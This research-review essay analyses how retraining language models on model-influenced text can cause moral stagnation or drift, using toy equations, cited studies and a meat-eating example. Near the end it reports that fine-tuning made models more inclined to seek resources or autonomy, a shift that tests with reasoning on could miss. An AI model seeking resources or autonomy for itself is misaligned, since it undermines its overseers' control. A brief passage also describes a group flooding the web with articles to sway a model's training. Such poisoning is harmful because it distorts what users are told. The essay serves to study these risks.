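This holds if ρ is below 1. ρ is larger when the data move further in response to a change in the model, and when a change in the data alters the training signal more. It is smaller when the loss rises more steeply as the model moves away from its best fit. If ρ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point. The exponent is the number of retrainings, not the number of years, so in this theory a model retrained more often reaches the same point sooner.

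### A rule for the next model's stance

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a version of the theory simple enough to work through by hand. Let a number represent a model's stance on eating meat, where 0 means that eating meat needs no defence and higher numbers mean stronger objections. Let s, the independent signal, be the view that people would express if no model had influenced them. The text they actually write expresses, on average, αs plus β times the current model's stance, where α is the weight of the independent signal and β is the feedback strength.

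A model that minimizes its squared error predicts the average of its training data. The next model's stance is therefore:

next stance = αs + β × current stance

The stance stops changing when the next one equals the current one. If m is that value, then m = αs + βm, which gives:

m = αs / (1 − β)

Subtracting m from both sides of the rule shows that the next model's distance from m is β times the current model's distance. The distance shrinks if β is between −1 and 1 and grows if β is outside that range.

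The value of m can be far from the independent signal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of this kind with αs set to 10. The stable value is 12.5 when β is 0.2, 25 when β is 0.6, and 100 when β is 0.9.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A scandal about farm conditions moves the independent view of eating meat from 0 to 1, and α is 0.6. The model in use when the scandal breaks has a stance of 0.

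| Feedback strength β | What people write if the model never changes | First retrained model | Second | Third | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.936 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.26 | 1.986 | Never settles |

With a β of 0.4, people's writing gives 60 percent of the weight to their own view and 40 percent to the model's. If the model is frozen at 0, the public therefore stays at 0.6, and the other two fifths of the change doesn't happen as long as people keep using that model, which is moral stagnation. Retraining ends this stagnation because each new model starts from what people wrote under the last one.

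With a β of 0.5, the two weights add up to 1.1, and views settle a fifth beyond the independent view. This drift isn't runaway, because each step is half the size of the one before. With a β of 1.1, each step is 10 percent larger than the last, so the drift is runaway.

People who simply average their own view with the model's can't overshoot the independent signal, because the weights add up to exactly 1. Views can overshoot only if something amplifies them as they pass between people and the model. The model might exaggerate the majority view in its training text, or people might become more confident because they mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion.

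Averaging can cause stagnation even in a model that the developer updates regularly. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90 percent on how prominently a site displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality. He points out that retraining eventually settles on quality. With a β of 0.9, however, closing nine tenths of the gap takes 22 retrainings, or 22 years at one retraining a year.

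Realistic values of β are hard to estimate. β would be 0.48 in the earlier example, where models supplied 48 percent of the signal in new text, but that example relied on a guess about how far people had moved towards the models' views.

### Retraining every year or every quarter

Under Hardt's rule, retraining frequency seems to matter a great deal. If β is 0.5, retraining once a year leaves 50 percent of the gap between the model and its final stance after one year, while retraining four times a year leaves about 6 percent (0.5⁴). If β is 1.1, one retraining multiplies any deviation by 1.10, and four multiply it by 1.46.

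These figures assume that people fully absorb each new model before the next one arrives, even if it arrives three months later. Few people change their minds about meat that fast. If their writing instead moves gradually towards its new level, at a rate k, the fraction e^(−kT) of the distance remains after T years. When k is 1 a year, their writing covers 63 percent of the distance in a year and 22 percent in three months.

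Leave aside the delay between collecting text and releasing a model. A new model's stance, m, then matches what people were writing on the day of its release. While it is in use, their writing moves from m towards αs + βm. The developer retrains after T years, when the writing has reached:

next stance = e^(−kT) × m + (1 − e^(−kT)) × (αs + βm)

The final stance is still αs / (1 − β). Each retraining now multiplies the distance from it by:

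g = 1 − (1 − β)(1 − e^(−kT))

With a β of 0.5, g is 1 − 0.5 × 0.632, or 0.68, for yearly retraining. For quarterly retraining it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.221, or 0.889, which compounds to 0.63 over four retrainings. After a year, 68 percent of the gap therefore remains with yearly retraining and 63 percent with quarterly, instead of 50 and 6 percent. With a β of 1.1, deviations grow by a factor of 1.06 a year with yearly retraining and 1.09 with quarterly, instead of 1.10 and 1.46. Even continuous retraining would leave 61 percent of the gap after a year at the lower β and multiply deviations by 1.11 at the higher one. Each model in the quarterly schedule has only a quarter as long to influence people, which cancels most of the effect of having four times as many models.

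Longer intervals make more difference. This table uses the same gradual adaptation and shows the position after ten years.

| Time between retrainings | Share of the gap left, β = 0.5 | Growth of a deviation, β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 2.40 times |
| 1 year | 2% | 1.85 times |
| 5 years | 25% | 1.21 times |
| 10 years | 50% | 1.10 times |

Moving from a ten-year retraining interval to a yearly one would remove most of the stagnation, but it would also speed up drift if feedback is strong. Moving from yearly to quarterly would change much less, though this depends on k. Slang, for example, may spread within weeks. If k were 12 a year, yearly retraining would leave 50 percent of the gap after one year and quarterly retraining 8 percent, close to the figures for instant adaptation.

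For positive β, changing the retraining interval T cannot move g across the threshold of 1, because g is below 1 whenever β is below 1 and above 1 whenever β is above 1. A company facing runaway drift could slow the drift by retraining less often, but could not stop it that way.

### Experiments with frequent and infrequent releases

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies populations that respond slowly, including one that follows the rule above. It also simulates a bank that scores loan applicants, who then adjust their details to improve their scores. One group of applicants reacts to the current scoring model, a second reacts one round late, and a third reacts two rounds late.

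The bank could retrain every round or wait three rounds for applicants to catch up. Both schedules led to the same stable model. Waiting took more time in every setting the researchers tried, but it took fewer retrainings, and so less computation, when applicants could make only small or moderate adjustments.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared a "greedy" learner, which releases a new model after every data point, with a "lazy" one, which collects many data points between releases. Below the feedback threshold, both approach the same stable model. In the simulations, the greedy learner did better when people reacted weakly to the model, and the lazy one when they reacted strongly. When reactions are strong, each small correction by the greedy learner shifts the data it is fitting, while the lazy learner can measure how people respond to one model before replacing it.

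This gives some support for waiting longer between retrainings when feedback is strong. But the researchers measured progress by the number of data points and releases, not by years, and no company releases a new chatbot after every sentence of training data. They also counted a model as better if it was closer to the stable model, which might be the echo chamber.

Retraining frequency can also change how people behave. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that whichever side adapts faster ends up following the other. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers study it and write emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to plan for how it will react, so they effectively move first.

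By the same reasoning, a chatbot retrained every quarter would tend to follow moral views that take years to change. This gives organised groups a reason to write text for the next model to train on, even though following moral views sounds safer than leading them. A fur trade association could publish hundreds of articles shortly before an expected training cutoff, and it would see any effect sooner if the time between retrainings were short.

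### The delay before release

The calculations so far let a developer train and release a model on the same day. In practice there is a lag, L, between the data cutoff and the release. The newest training text is L old on the day a model comes out and L + T old on the day its successor replaces it. If use is steady in between, the average age is:

average age of the newest training text = L + T/2

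If a model is released four months after its data cutoff, the average time since the cutoff while it is in use is ten months with yearly retraining, five and a half with quarterly retraining, and four and a half with monthly retraining. A company that already retrains quarterly would gain more from shortening the lag before release by two months than from retraining continuously. But a model's views may be several years older than its cutoff, so saving a few months may make little practical difference.

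The lag also slows the feedback loop. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's training data end in the month Fable 5 came out, so they can include very little text that Fable 5 influenced and instead reflect the influence of earlier models.

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and stops collecting training text four months before each release. A model released in January can first influence the text collected for the July release, because collection for that release ends in March. Each feedback cycle therefore takes six months, so a year contains two cycles instead of four. Under Hardt's original rule, with instant adaptation, quarterly retraining at a β of 0.5 would leave 25 percent of the gap after a year, compared with 6 percent without the lag. At a β of 1.1, deviations would grow by a factor of 1.21 instead of 1.46. The figures for yearly retraining would stay the same, since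 each model would still have eight months to influence its successor's data.

### Why controlling strong feedback preserves direction but not size

If the retraining interval can't stop runaway drift, the developer needs another method. Hardt's main result is that retraining can settle even when β is far above 1 if the data contain some independent signal and the developer limits the size of the model's predictions.

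One way to do this is regularization, which adds a penalty for large predictions to the training loss. If δ is the strength of the penalty, the rule becomes:

next stance = (αs + β × current stance) / (1 + δ)

For positive feedback, the stance now settles whenever δ is greater than β − 1, and it settles at αs / (1 + δ − β). In the example with a β of 1.1, a δ of 0.5 gives a final stance of 1.5, a δ of 1 gives 0.67, and a δ of 2.2 gives 0.29. All three are positive, so the model has correctly learned that people now object to eating meat, but how strongly it objects depends on the developer's choice of δ. A δ of 0.7 would give exactly 1, but the developer would already need to know α and β to choose it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularization can remove the meaningful stable points.

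The penalty also pulls every stance towards 0, so somebody has to decide which moral view counts as 0. On a video site, 0 might mean no watch time. If 0 is the view that eating meat needs no defence, the penalty pulls stances towards the old consensus.

The other method is normalization. After each retraining, the developer rescales all the model's stances together to a fixed overall size, keeping only their proportions. Suppose people's independent objections to fur and meat are 0.8 and 0.6, and the first model objects only to fur, with stances of 1 and 0. If α is 0.6 and β is 1.1, the next three models' stances are 0.97 and 0.22, then 0.93 and 0.36, then 0.89 and 0.45, approaching 0.8 and 0.6. Hardt proves that this works for any positive β, although stronger feedback slows convergence.

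Normalization preserves only the direction of the independent signal, meaning how views on different questions compare. That is enough to rank videos, but for moral change, the size of the signal is often all that matters. People might object to fur more than meat both in a society where 4 percent think eating meat is wrong and in one where 60 percent do, and a normalized model would not distinguish the two. With a single question, normalization leaves only the sign, for or against.

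Even the ranking is preserved only if feedback is about equally strong on every question. Hardt notes that the stable stances can otherwise point in a different direction. Suppose the independent objections are 1 for fur and 0.8 for meat, and α is 0.6 for both. If β is 0.2 for fur and 0.6 for meat, because people ask chatbots about food far more often than about clothing, the final stances are 0.75 for fur and 1.2 for meat, so the order reverses even though both values of β are well below 1.

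Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, offer a different guarantee for strong feedback. In their setup, the developer keeps every model within fixed limits, retrains on the whole history of data, and gives each user a randomly chosen model from all those trained so far. For suitable losses, this mixture becomes stable however people respond. But stability is a weak guarantee here, because it can look more like value lock-in than safety. If the scale of objections ended at 5, a β of 1.1 could push everybody to 5, and a model at 5 would be stable because the limits allow nothing that fits the data better.

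### When people react against the model

Feedback can also be negative. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a forecast of a slow journey keeps drivers off the route, which makes the journey faster. The moral equivalent is backlash, as when people avoid a phrase because it sounds like something a chatbot would say.

If people move away from the model's view by half the difference between its view and their own, β is −0.5 and α is 1.5. If the independent view then moves from 0 to 1 while the model stays at 0, people react against the model and end up at 1.5, past their own view. In this case, an outdated model would speed up moral change. If the developer retrains and people adapt fully each time, the successive models' stances are 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.94, and they settle at 1.

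The interval matters most when backlash is strong. With a β of −1.1 and instant adaptation, the swings grow at every retraining, whatever the interval. With gradual adaptation at a k of 1 per year, each yearly retraining cuts the distance from the final stance to a third of what it was, and retraining every quarter removes the swings entirely. Retraining every ten years still makes the swings grow, because people have time to react in full to each model before the next one arrives. The swings start to grow once the interval exceeds about three years. Rare updates therefore make views unstable, which is the reverse of the simple account.

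Farina and Perdomo describe an extreme case in which people jump to 1 whenever the model is at or below one half, and to 0 whenever it is above. A model that learns only from the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever, whatever the interval between retrainings, because people respond fully to each version. If the model learns from all the data so far, the older data dampen the swings, and its stance goes 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half.

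### When society moves by itself

In the scandal example, the independent view changed once and then stayed the same. Real moral views keep changing for reasons unrelated to chatbots. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models this by splitting the data into a share that responds to the model and a share that changes independently of it.

The independent share makes strong feedback easier to handle. If a fifth of the data doesn't depend on the model, a response of 1.1 falls to 0.88, which is below the threshold. But the stable point now moves too, and retraining has to track it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra error from retraining on the latest data is limited by the model's starting distance from the stable point plus the total distance that point moves. Retraining therefore works well if society changes slowly, but badly if it changes erratically.

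In their simulation of credit scoring, a larger share of independent data helped the model when that data stayed fixed, but made its errors worse when that data jumped at random every round. By this standard, a steady decline in the acceptance of eating meat should be easy to follow, while a sudden reversal, like the recent falls in Gallup's figures, would be harder.

The gradual version of Hardt's rule shows how this affects stagnation. Suppose the independent view moves by one point a year for ten years, k is 1 per year, α is 0.6 and β is 0.4. The figures do not include the delay before release.

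| Model in use | How far people's writing has moved after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 points |
| Retrained every 3 months | 8.3 points |
| Retrained every year | 8.0 points |
| Never retrained | 5.4 points |

People adapt gradually, so even without a model their writing trails the independent view by one point. A retrained model widens this gap, but the gap eventually stops growing, and their writing then moves at the full pace of one point a year. With a frozen model, their writing moves at only 0.6 points a year, so the gap keeps growing for as long as they rely on the model.

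If feedback is strong, even a constantly updated model can keep people's writing far behind their independent view. When α and β add up to 1 and the developer retrains continuously, the writing eventually trails the independent view by v / (k(1 − β)), where v is the yearly change. With v at one point a year, the gap is 1.7 points when β is 0.4 and 10 points, or ten years of change, when β is 0.9.

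### What the models leave out

Hardt's rule treats the public as having a single opinion. Two camps could move apart without changing the average, and the rule would miss this polarization. It also keeps β constant, but people might trust a chatbot less as its answers become stranger, which could stop runaway drift long before the rule predicts.

The rule also assumes a single model. The public uses several, and each company trains on text that its competitors' models have influenced. Suppose two models each account for half of the β of 0.4 in the scandal example. If one company freezes its model at 0 while the other keeps retraining, people's views settle at 0.75, compared with 0.6 if both models were frozen at 0 and 1 if both companies kept retraining. One company's choice of interval therefore controls only part of the feedback. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to several developers,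 but it again ensures only that no developer has a reason to change its mixture of models.

Random error also keeps a model from settling completely when it is retrained on a fixed number of new examples each time, as Kabra and Patel (2024) show in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*. In the long run, the model's average squared error is proportional to 1 / (N(1 − β²)), where N is the number of examples and β is the strength of the feedback. A β of 0.9 makes this error about five times as large as it would be without feedback. Language models train on so much text that the error should be tiny for common views, but it could be substantial for a moral question that few people write about.

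Two further assumptions are harder to justify. Hardt's basic rule assumes that each new model learns only from text written while the previous one was in use. Real developers also keep decades of older text, which weakens the feedback but slows the response to real change. The rule also assumes that a model's stance comes entirely from its training text. If post-training sets the stance instead, a company could retrain every month without changing its chatbot's answers about meat.

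## How does the weight given to recent text change the outcome?

A company that retrains its model in December 2026 can draw on a year of new text and decades of older text. If it gives the older text too much weight, the model can reflect views that people have abandoned, but favoring the new text too heavily gives earlier models more influence over the next one.

### Ways to combine old and new text

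The most thorough option is to train a new model from scratch on all the text, old and new. Continuing to train the existing model takes less compute, but if the developer uses only new text, the model may lose some of what it learned from older text. Mixing older text into the update, called *replay*, reduces this loss. The developer can give new text a fixed share of each update, give every month so far an equal share, or give each month's text less weight as it ages.

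In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared these options on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the first month, then updated it once for each of the other 113, using about a billion tokens per update. The figures below show how much higher each method's perplexity was than that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together.

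| How each update divided its text | Newest month's share | Excess perplexity on earlier months | Excess perplexity on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 100% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Fixed share | 90% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Fixed share | 70% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Fixed share | 50% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Fixed share | 10% | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Equal share per month | Falls to 0.9% | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| Declining weight | 50% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

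An even mix of new and old text was a good compromise because moving far in either direction worsened some predictions more than it improved others. Cutting the newest month's share from 50 to 10 percent barely improved predictions of earlier text but made predictions of current text much worse. Dropping old text did the reverse. Li and colleagues recommend a share of about half or slightly more. With twice the total training text and smaller adjustments in later updates, the even mix roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation.

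The declining weight gave the newest month half of each update, the ten months before it a quarter, the ten before those an eighth, and so on. This schedule did worse on both measures than giving the newest month 70 percent and spreading the rest evenly.

Giving each month an equal share of every update also gives older months more training overall, because they appear in more updates. The second month appears in all 113 updates, and its shares add up to more than four whole updates, while the last month gets less than a hundredth of one. Later training tends to have a stronger effect, but this imbalance probably helps explain why the method followed current text so poorly.

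The best mixture also depended on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on the documentation of two programming libraries, NumPy (from 1995) and PyTorch (from 2016). Cutting the newest month's share from 90 to 10 percent lowered the excess perplexity on current NumPy documentation from 7.5 to 4.6 percent, but raised it on current PyTorch documentation from 8.7 to 18.6 percent. The extra old text didn't help with older versions of the PyTorch documentation either, because much of that text was written before the library existed.

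Older text contains little about some moral questions, just as it contains little about PyTorch. Few people in 2000 had written about whether parents should post photographs of their children online. A developer who replays a lot of text from that time adds almost nothing on this question and leaves less room for text from the years when people argued about it. Older text probably contains much more that is still useful about promises or theft, so a single replay share is unlikely to suit every moral question.

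### How much models forget

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found much less forgetting. They continued training six open models on web pages collected after each model's cutoff, without adding any old text, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their cutoff, and five also improved on questions about earlier events. Each model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of where it started.

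The likely reason is that the new crawls consisted largely of pages that Common Crawl had visited before. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in them were new, so training on "new" text included a good deal of replay.

Many individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, the larger OLMo 2 model switched from wrong to right on 26 percent and from right to wrong on 9 percent. Across all their training settings, Öncel and colleagues estimate that models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one they gained. Some of these switches may be lucky or unlucky guesses.

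When the new text repeats less of the old, forgetting can be severe. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained two models only on sentences that Wikipedia's editors had added or changed. Accuracy on questions about the older articles fell from 54.3 to 11.7 percent for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 50.2 to 43.0 percent for one with 3 billion. If the questions had four options, as in the test they imitate, guessing would score 25 percent, so the smaller model had probably lost some of its ability to answer in the required format as well as some knowledge.

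Overlap between crawls can't fully explain why the first two studies disagree, because the monthly crawls in *TiC-LM* also revisit old pages. But its models went through 113 updates covering eleven years, so small losses could accumulate, whereas Öncel and colleagues trained on less than a year and a half of crawls. The studies also measured different things. Perplexity on web pages depends on all the text, including formatting that goes out of fashion, while news questions test facts that later pages often repeat. When Li and colleagues looked only at names in Wikipedia text, training without replay did about as well as training with it.

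None of these studies measured moral stances. If stances behave like facts, an assumption that people keep repeating should survive training on new text alone. Each new crawl contains many meat recipes, so a model is unlikely to forget that most people think eating meat needs no defence. Arguments that people have stopped making would fade first. However, Öncel and colleagues used pages selected for educational value, which screens out commercial and entertainment pages, where many unstated assumptions about food appear.

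More selective replay could have an unwanted moral effect. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replay on Demand* that replaying a fixed share of old text wastes training on material the model still remembers. Their method instead replays the old passages that the updated model predicts worse than the original model did. It reduced forgetting when they adapted models to legal and German text. But if a model has become worse at predicting old columns defending fur farming because opinion has moved on, the method would count this as forgetting and replay more of those columns.

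### Replacing old text or keeping it

Hardt calculates how these choices affect a feedback loop. He assumes a fixed human source, a set of probabilities for what people would write next in any context, and measures the gap between these and the model's probabilities. In the first case, the developer discards old text each time and trains on fresh human text and text from the latest model. The gap then shrinks geometrically, as under his basic rule, with the latest model's share of the text replacing β. If half the text is fresh, 6 percent of the gap remains after four rounds.

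In the second case, the developer keeps everything. Suppose the starting pool contains 10 units of text, and each round adds one unit of human text and one from the latest model. After the first round the pool has 12 units. The generated unit changes nothing, because it matches the model, which already matched the pool. The human unit makes up a twelfth of the total and closes a twelfth of the gap. After four rounds, the share of the gap left is:

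11/12 × 13/14 × 15/16 × 17/18 = 0.75

Each round closes a smaller fraction of the gap than the last because the pool keeps growing, so the gap shrinks polynomially, here roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Half the gap remains after 16 rounds, and it takes about 1,340 rounds to shrink to 6 percent of its original size.

Generated text causes little of the early delay, and the ten original units cause most of it. If the developer removed all the generated text and added only the human unit each round, 71 percent of the gap would remain after four rounds, compared with 75 percent if the generated text stayed. Removing it matters more later, since 6 percent of the gap would remain after 150 rounds.

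In both cases, each round closes a fraction of the gap equal to the weight on new text multiplied by the share of that text written by humans. Recency weighting raises the weight, and filtering out generated text raises the human share. For example, a developer could keep the old text but give new text half the weight each round, so that older text counts for less and less. If half the new text is human-written, each round closes a quarter of the gap, and 32 percent of it remains after four rounds.

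The gap's slow decline also depends on the pool gaining the same amount of text each round. If the pool instead grew by a fifth every round, new text would always make up a sixth of it, and the gap would shrink geometrically again. The growth of the web therefore keeps the pool somewhat recent without any deliberate weighting.

If human views keep moving, the gap never closes completely. Suppose they move by one point a year, and each yearly update closes a quarter of the gap. The model eventually trails by three points after each update and by four just before the next. If the developer keeps all the old text and adds the same amount of new text each year, the new text makes up a smaller share of the pool each time, and the model falls further behind. This would be a cause of moral stagnation even when the developer retrains the model on schedule.

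### A permanent share for text from before chatbots

A developer worried about drift could reserve a fixed share of every training run for text from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. This differs from keeping everything, because the reserved text never changes.

In the earlier example of an invented scandal, the independent view of eating meat moves from 0 to 1. The stance in recent text is 0.6 times that view plus β times the current model's stance, while the stance in the reserved text remains 0. If w is the share of training that goes to recent text, the model's stance settles at 0.6w / (1 − βw), provided βw is below 1.

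| Share of recent text | Final stance, β = 0.4 | Final stance, β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | Never settles |
| 90% | 0.84 | 54 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.07 |

When feedback is weak, reserving part of the training for old text only does harm. At a β of 0.4, with half the training reserved this way, the model levels off at 0.38 instead of reaching 1. People's writing levels off at 0.75, so a quarter of the moral change never appears in what they write.

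When feedback is strong, the same text can stop runaway drift. At a β of 1.1, the stance settles if recent text makes up less than about 91 percent of training, but it can settle far from the independent view. At 90 percent, the final stance is 54 times the independent view. To match that view, the developer would have to set the share of recent text at about 59 percent, which requires knowing the feedback strength in advance.

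This drift would continue even if all past text kept its natural weight. The training pool would still absorb the drifting text, so each new model would shift less, but the total drift would keep growing. Only text that models can't influence keeps the next model from drifting, and it keeps that model near the views of 2022.

### Why recent human text is not independent

Hardt's language-model results assume that fresh human text is the same whatever the model does. That assumption is reasonable for text from before late 2022, at least as far as chatbots are concerned, but doubtful for newer text, even when a person wrote the first draft and signed the final version.

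In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving each writer's meaning. Classifiers scored the posts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Models from every family tested shifted opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. A model's own stance only moderately predicted the direction of the shift. The models expressed positive views of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make posts about it more negative.

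In a simulated social network, people read their neighbours' edited posts, moved their own opinions towards them, and then wrote new posts that the model edited again. Repeating this process could shift the average opinion much further than a single edit would.

Heavy use of a model may also remove opinions altogether. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took neither side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have delegated more of the writing.

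Their second experiment avoids this problem. They gave models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small, varied changes, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

The influence may extend to what people write without help. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that political discussion on Reddit became more polarised after ChatGPT's release. The analysis compares users' comments with their own earlier ones, so a change in who was posting is unlikely to explain the result, though political events might.

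These effects weaken the theory in two ways. If people move part of the way towards the model's view, fresh text closes less of the gap. In the example where half the text is fresh, a shift of one fifth would leave 13 percent of the gap after four rounds instead of 6 percent. Consistent editing is worse because it changes where the process ends. If editing makes the average human post slightly more favourable to gun control, retraining converges on the edited average, and further rounds will not recover what people meant to write.

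A developer therefore has to choose between text that is current and text that is free of chatbot influence. No mixture of the two shows what people would think today if they had never used a chatbot.

### Dates and provenance records

Provenance records would show when someone wrote a text and whether a model helped. Dates are easiest to obtain for formal documents. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes yearly models, from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web text sorted by the latest date each document could have been produced.

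Ordinary web pages are harder to date. *TiMoE* (2025) sorted web text by crawl date and warned that this often differs from the date of writing. Crawl dates are good enough for excluding chatbot text, since any page in a 2021 crawl was written by then. But a page in a 2026 crawl may date from 2009, so crawl dates are a poor guide to current opinion.

Weighting training data by crawl date favors recent text less than it appears to, because new crawls also collect old pages. If the newest crawl makes up half the training data and 30 to 40 percent of its pages are new to the crawler, those new pages make up only about 15 to 20 percent of the training data. Better dates would let a developer weight text by when it was written instead of when it was collected.

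Records of model use would depend partly on writers' honesty, and they would miss writers whom a chatbot had already persuaded.

### Filters for generated text

Detectors can be very accurate under controlled conditions. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports per-token accuracy of up to 99.6 percent on text from 21 models. The researchers knew the source of the machine text because they had generated it themselves. But a web page may be written by an unfamiliar model, or drafted by a person and revised by a model.

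The detection rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for English give a more cautious estimate. If models wrote a third of a collection, about 13 percent of the text left after filtering at those rates would still be machine-written. Detectors are also weakest on short texts, including many of the comments where people argue about moral questions.

A developer could instead favour well-connected sites, where machine-written text is less common. But about 70 percent of the pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample are on the two least connected groups of sites, including pages from small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A new moral view may well appear on a personal site before a university or national newspaper covers it, so this filter could make a model slower to reflect moral change.

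### Commissioned writing and surveys

Paying people to write would provide current text from known authors, but the developer would have to supervise them to keep them from using a model. When Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 people access to a model, only 12 refused to let it generate any of their essay. Filling a twentieth of one monthly update in *TiC-LM* would also take about 37,000 essays of a thousand words each, and commercial models train on far more text. Commissioned writing is therefore more practical for a few contested questions than as a general replacement for the web.

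Surveys need far fewer words and can include people who never write online. They could correct for groups that write more than their share, as objectors to eating meat probably do. But they do not provide the arguments, and many respondents will have used chatbots too.

### Training on dated documents

Another approach is to attach a date to each document during training. The model could then learn that a 1995 column about divorce describes 1995, so old text would add knowledge without making answers about the present outdated. Li and colleagues suggest trying this in future work. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes earlier research by Dhingra and colleagues that made time explicit so that users could ask for facts as of a given date.

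Moral views are a harder test. Ordinary models barely changed their survey estimates when researchers named a year, but their developers may never have trained them to connect documents with dates. Researchers could train two models on the same text, one with dates and one without, and check whether the model trained with dates better reproduced old and new survey answers.

Finance researchers, among others, go further and train a separate date-limited model for each period. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT, which covers 2013 to 2024. These models are small, with at most 1.55 billion parameters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies the same idea to a much earlier date. Such a model is free of chatbot influence but useless as a guide to current opinion.

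Comparing the moral answers of versions from just before and just after ChatGPT's release would be more informative, but any difference would still combine ordinary moral change with the influence of chatbots.

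## Do a model's moral stances come from recent text or from later training?

The calculations about retraining and recency assume that a model takes its moral stances from its training text. Pretraining does give a model some values. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* tests a 2021 version of GPT-3, from a time when developers released models with very little post-training. When asked to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures, the model repeatedly changed the values in them, including those behind Australia's firearms policy. The pretraining text is the most likely source of those changes. Today's chatbots go through far more post-training, which may override much of what they learned earlier.

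### Measuring stances during post-training

Bhatia and colleagues, in *Value Drifts*, followed four small pretrained models through post-training: two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3. They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from PRISM, an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates gives three shares that add up to 1. Two measures then describe how a share changes:

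drift magnitude = share after training − share before training

drift time = training steps until the share gets close to its highest or lowest value / all training steps

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, for which the researchers used two public collections: WildChat, the chatbot conversations that Qiu and colleagues analysed, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral share on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral share by only 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15.

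Both versions had the same pretraining text and the same data cutoff, so only the example answers can explain the difference. Each version's stance on immigration also matched the most common one in its collection of examples, though nobody had assembled either collection to teach a model such a stance. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

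WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the new models probably learned their neutrality from older ones. This is a second route for the feedback loop, and measuring how much of the web is machine-written would not detect it. A model pretrained on this month's newspapers could still pick up GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides if it were later trained on GPT-3.5's answers.

The second stage was preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues report little or no change in stance with two standard collections of preferences. That is true of abortion, where no share moved by more than 0.13, but not of climate change, where one of the three training methods raised support by 0.27.

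The effect is usually small because the better and worse answers in these collections differ mainly in style, so the researchers used 9,453 prompts to generate pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimization on these pairs raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 on one of the standard collections. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing it. Another method, PPO, barely changed the stance in either direction, because it penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. Stances moved further when the researchers weakened that penalty.

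Fine-tuning on one subject can also change behaviour on others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Both became more willing to help with harmful requests and more inclined to seek resources or autonomy for themselves. One model normally reasons before it answers, and its answers barely changed until 90 percent of the advice was harmful. With its reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An update intended only to improve medical answers might therefore alter moral ones too, and tests with reasoning switched on could miss the change.

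### Comparing one version with the next

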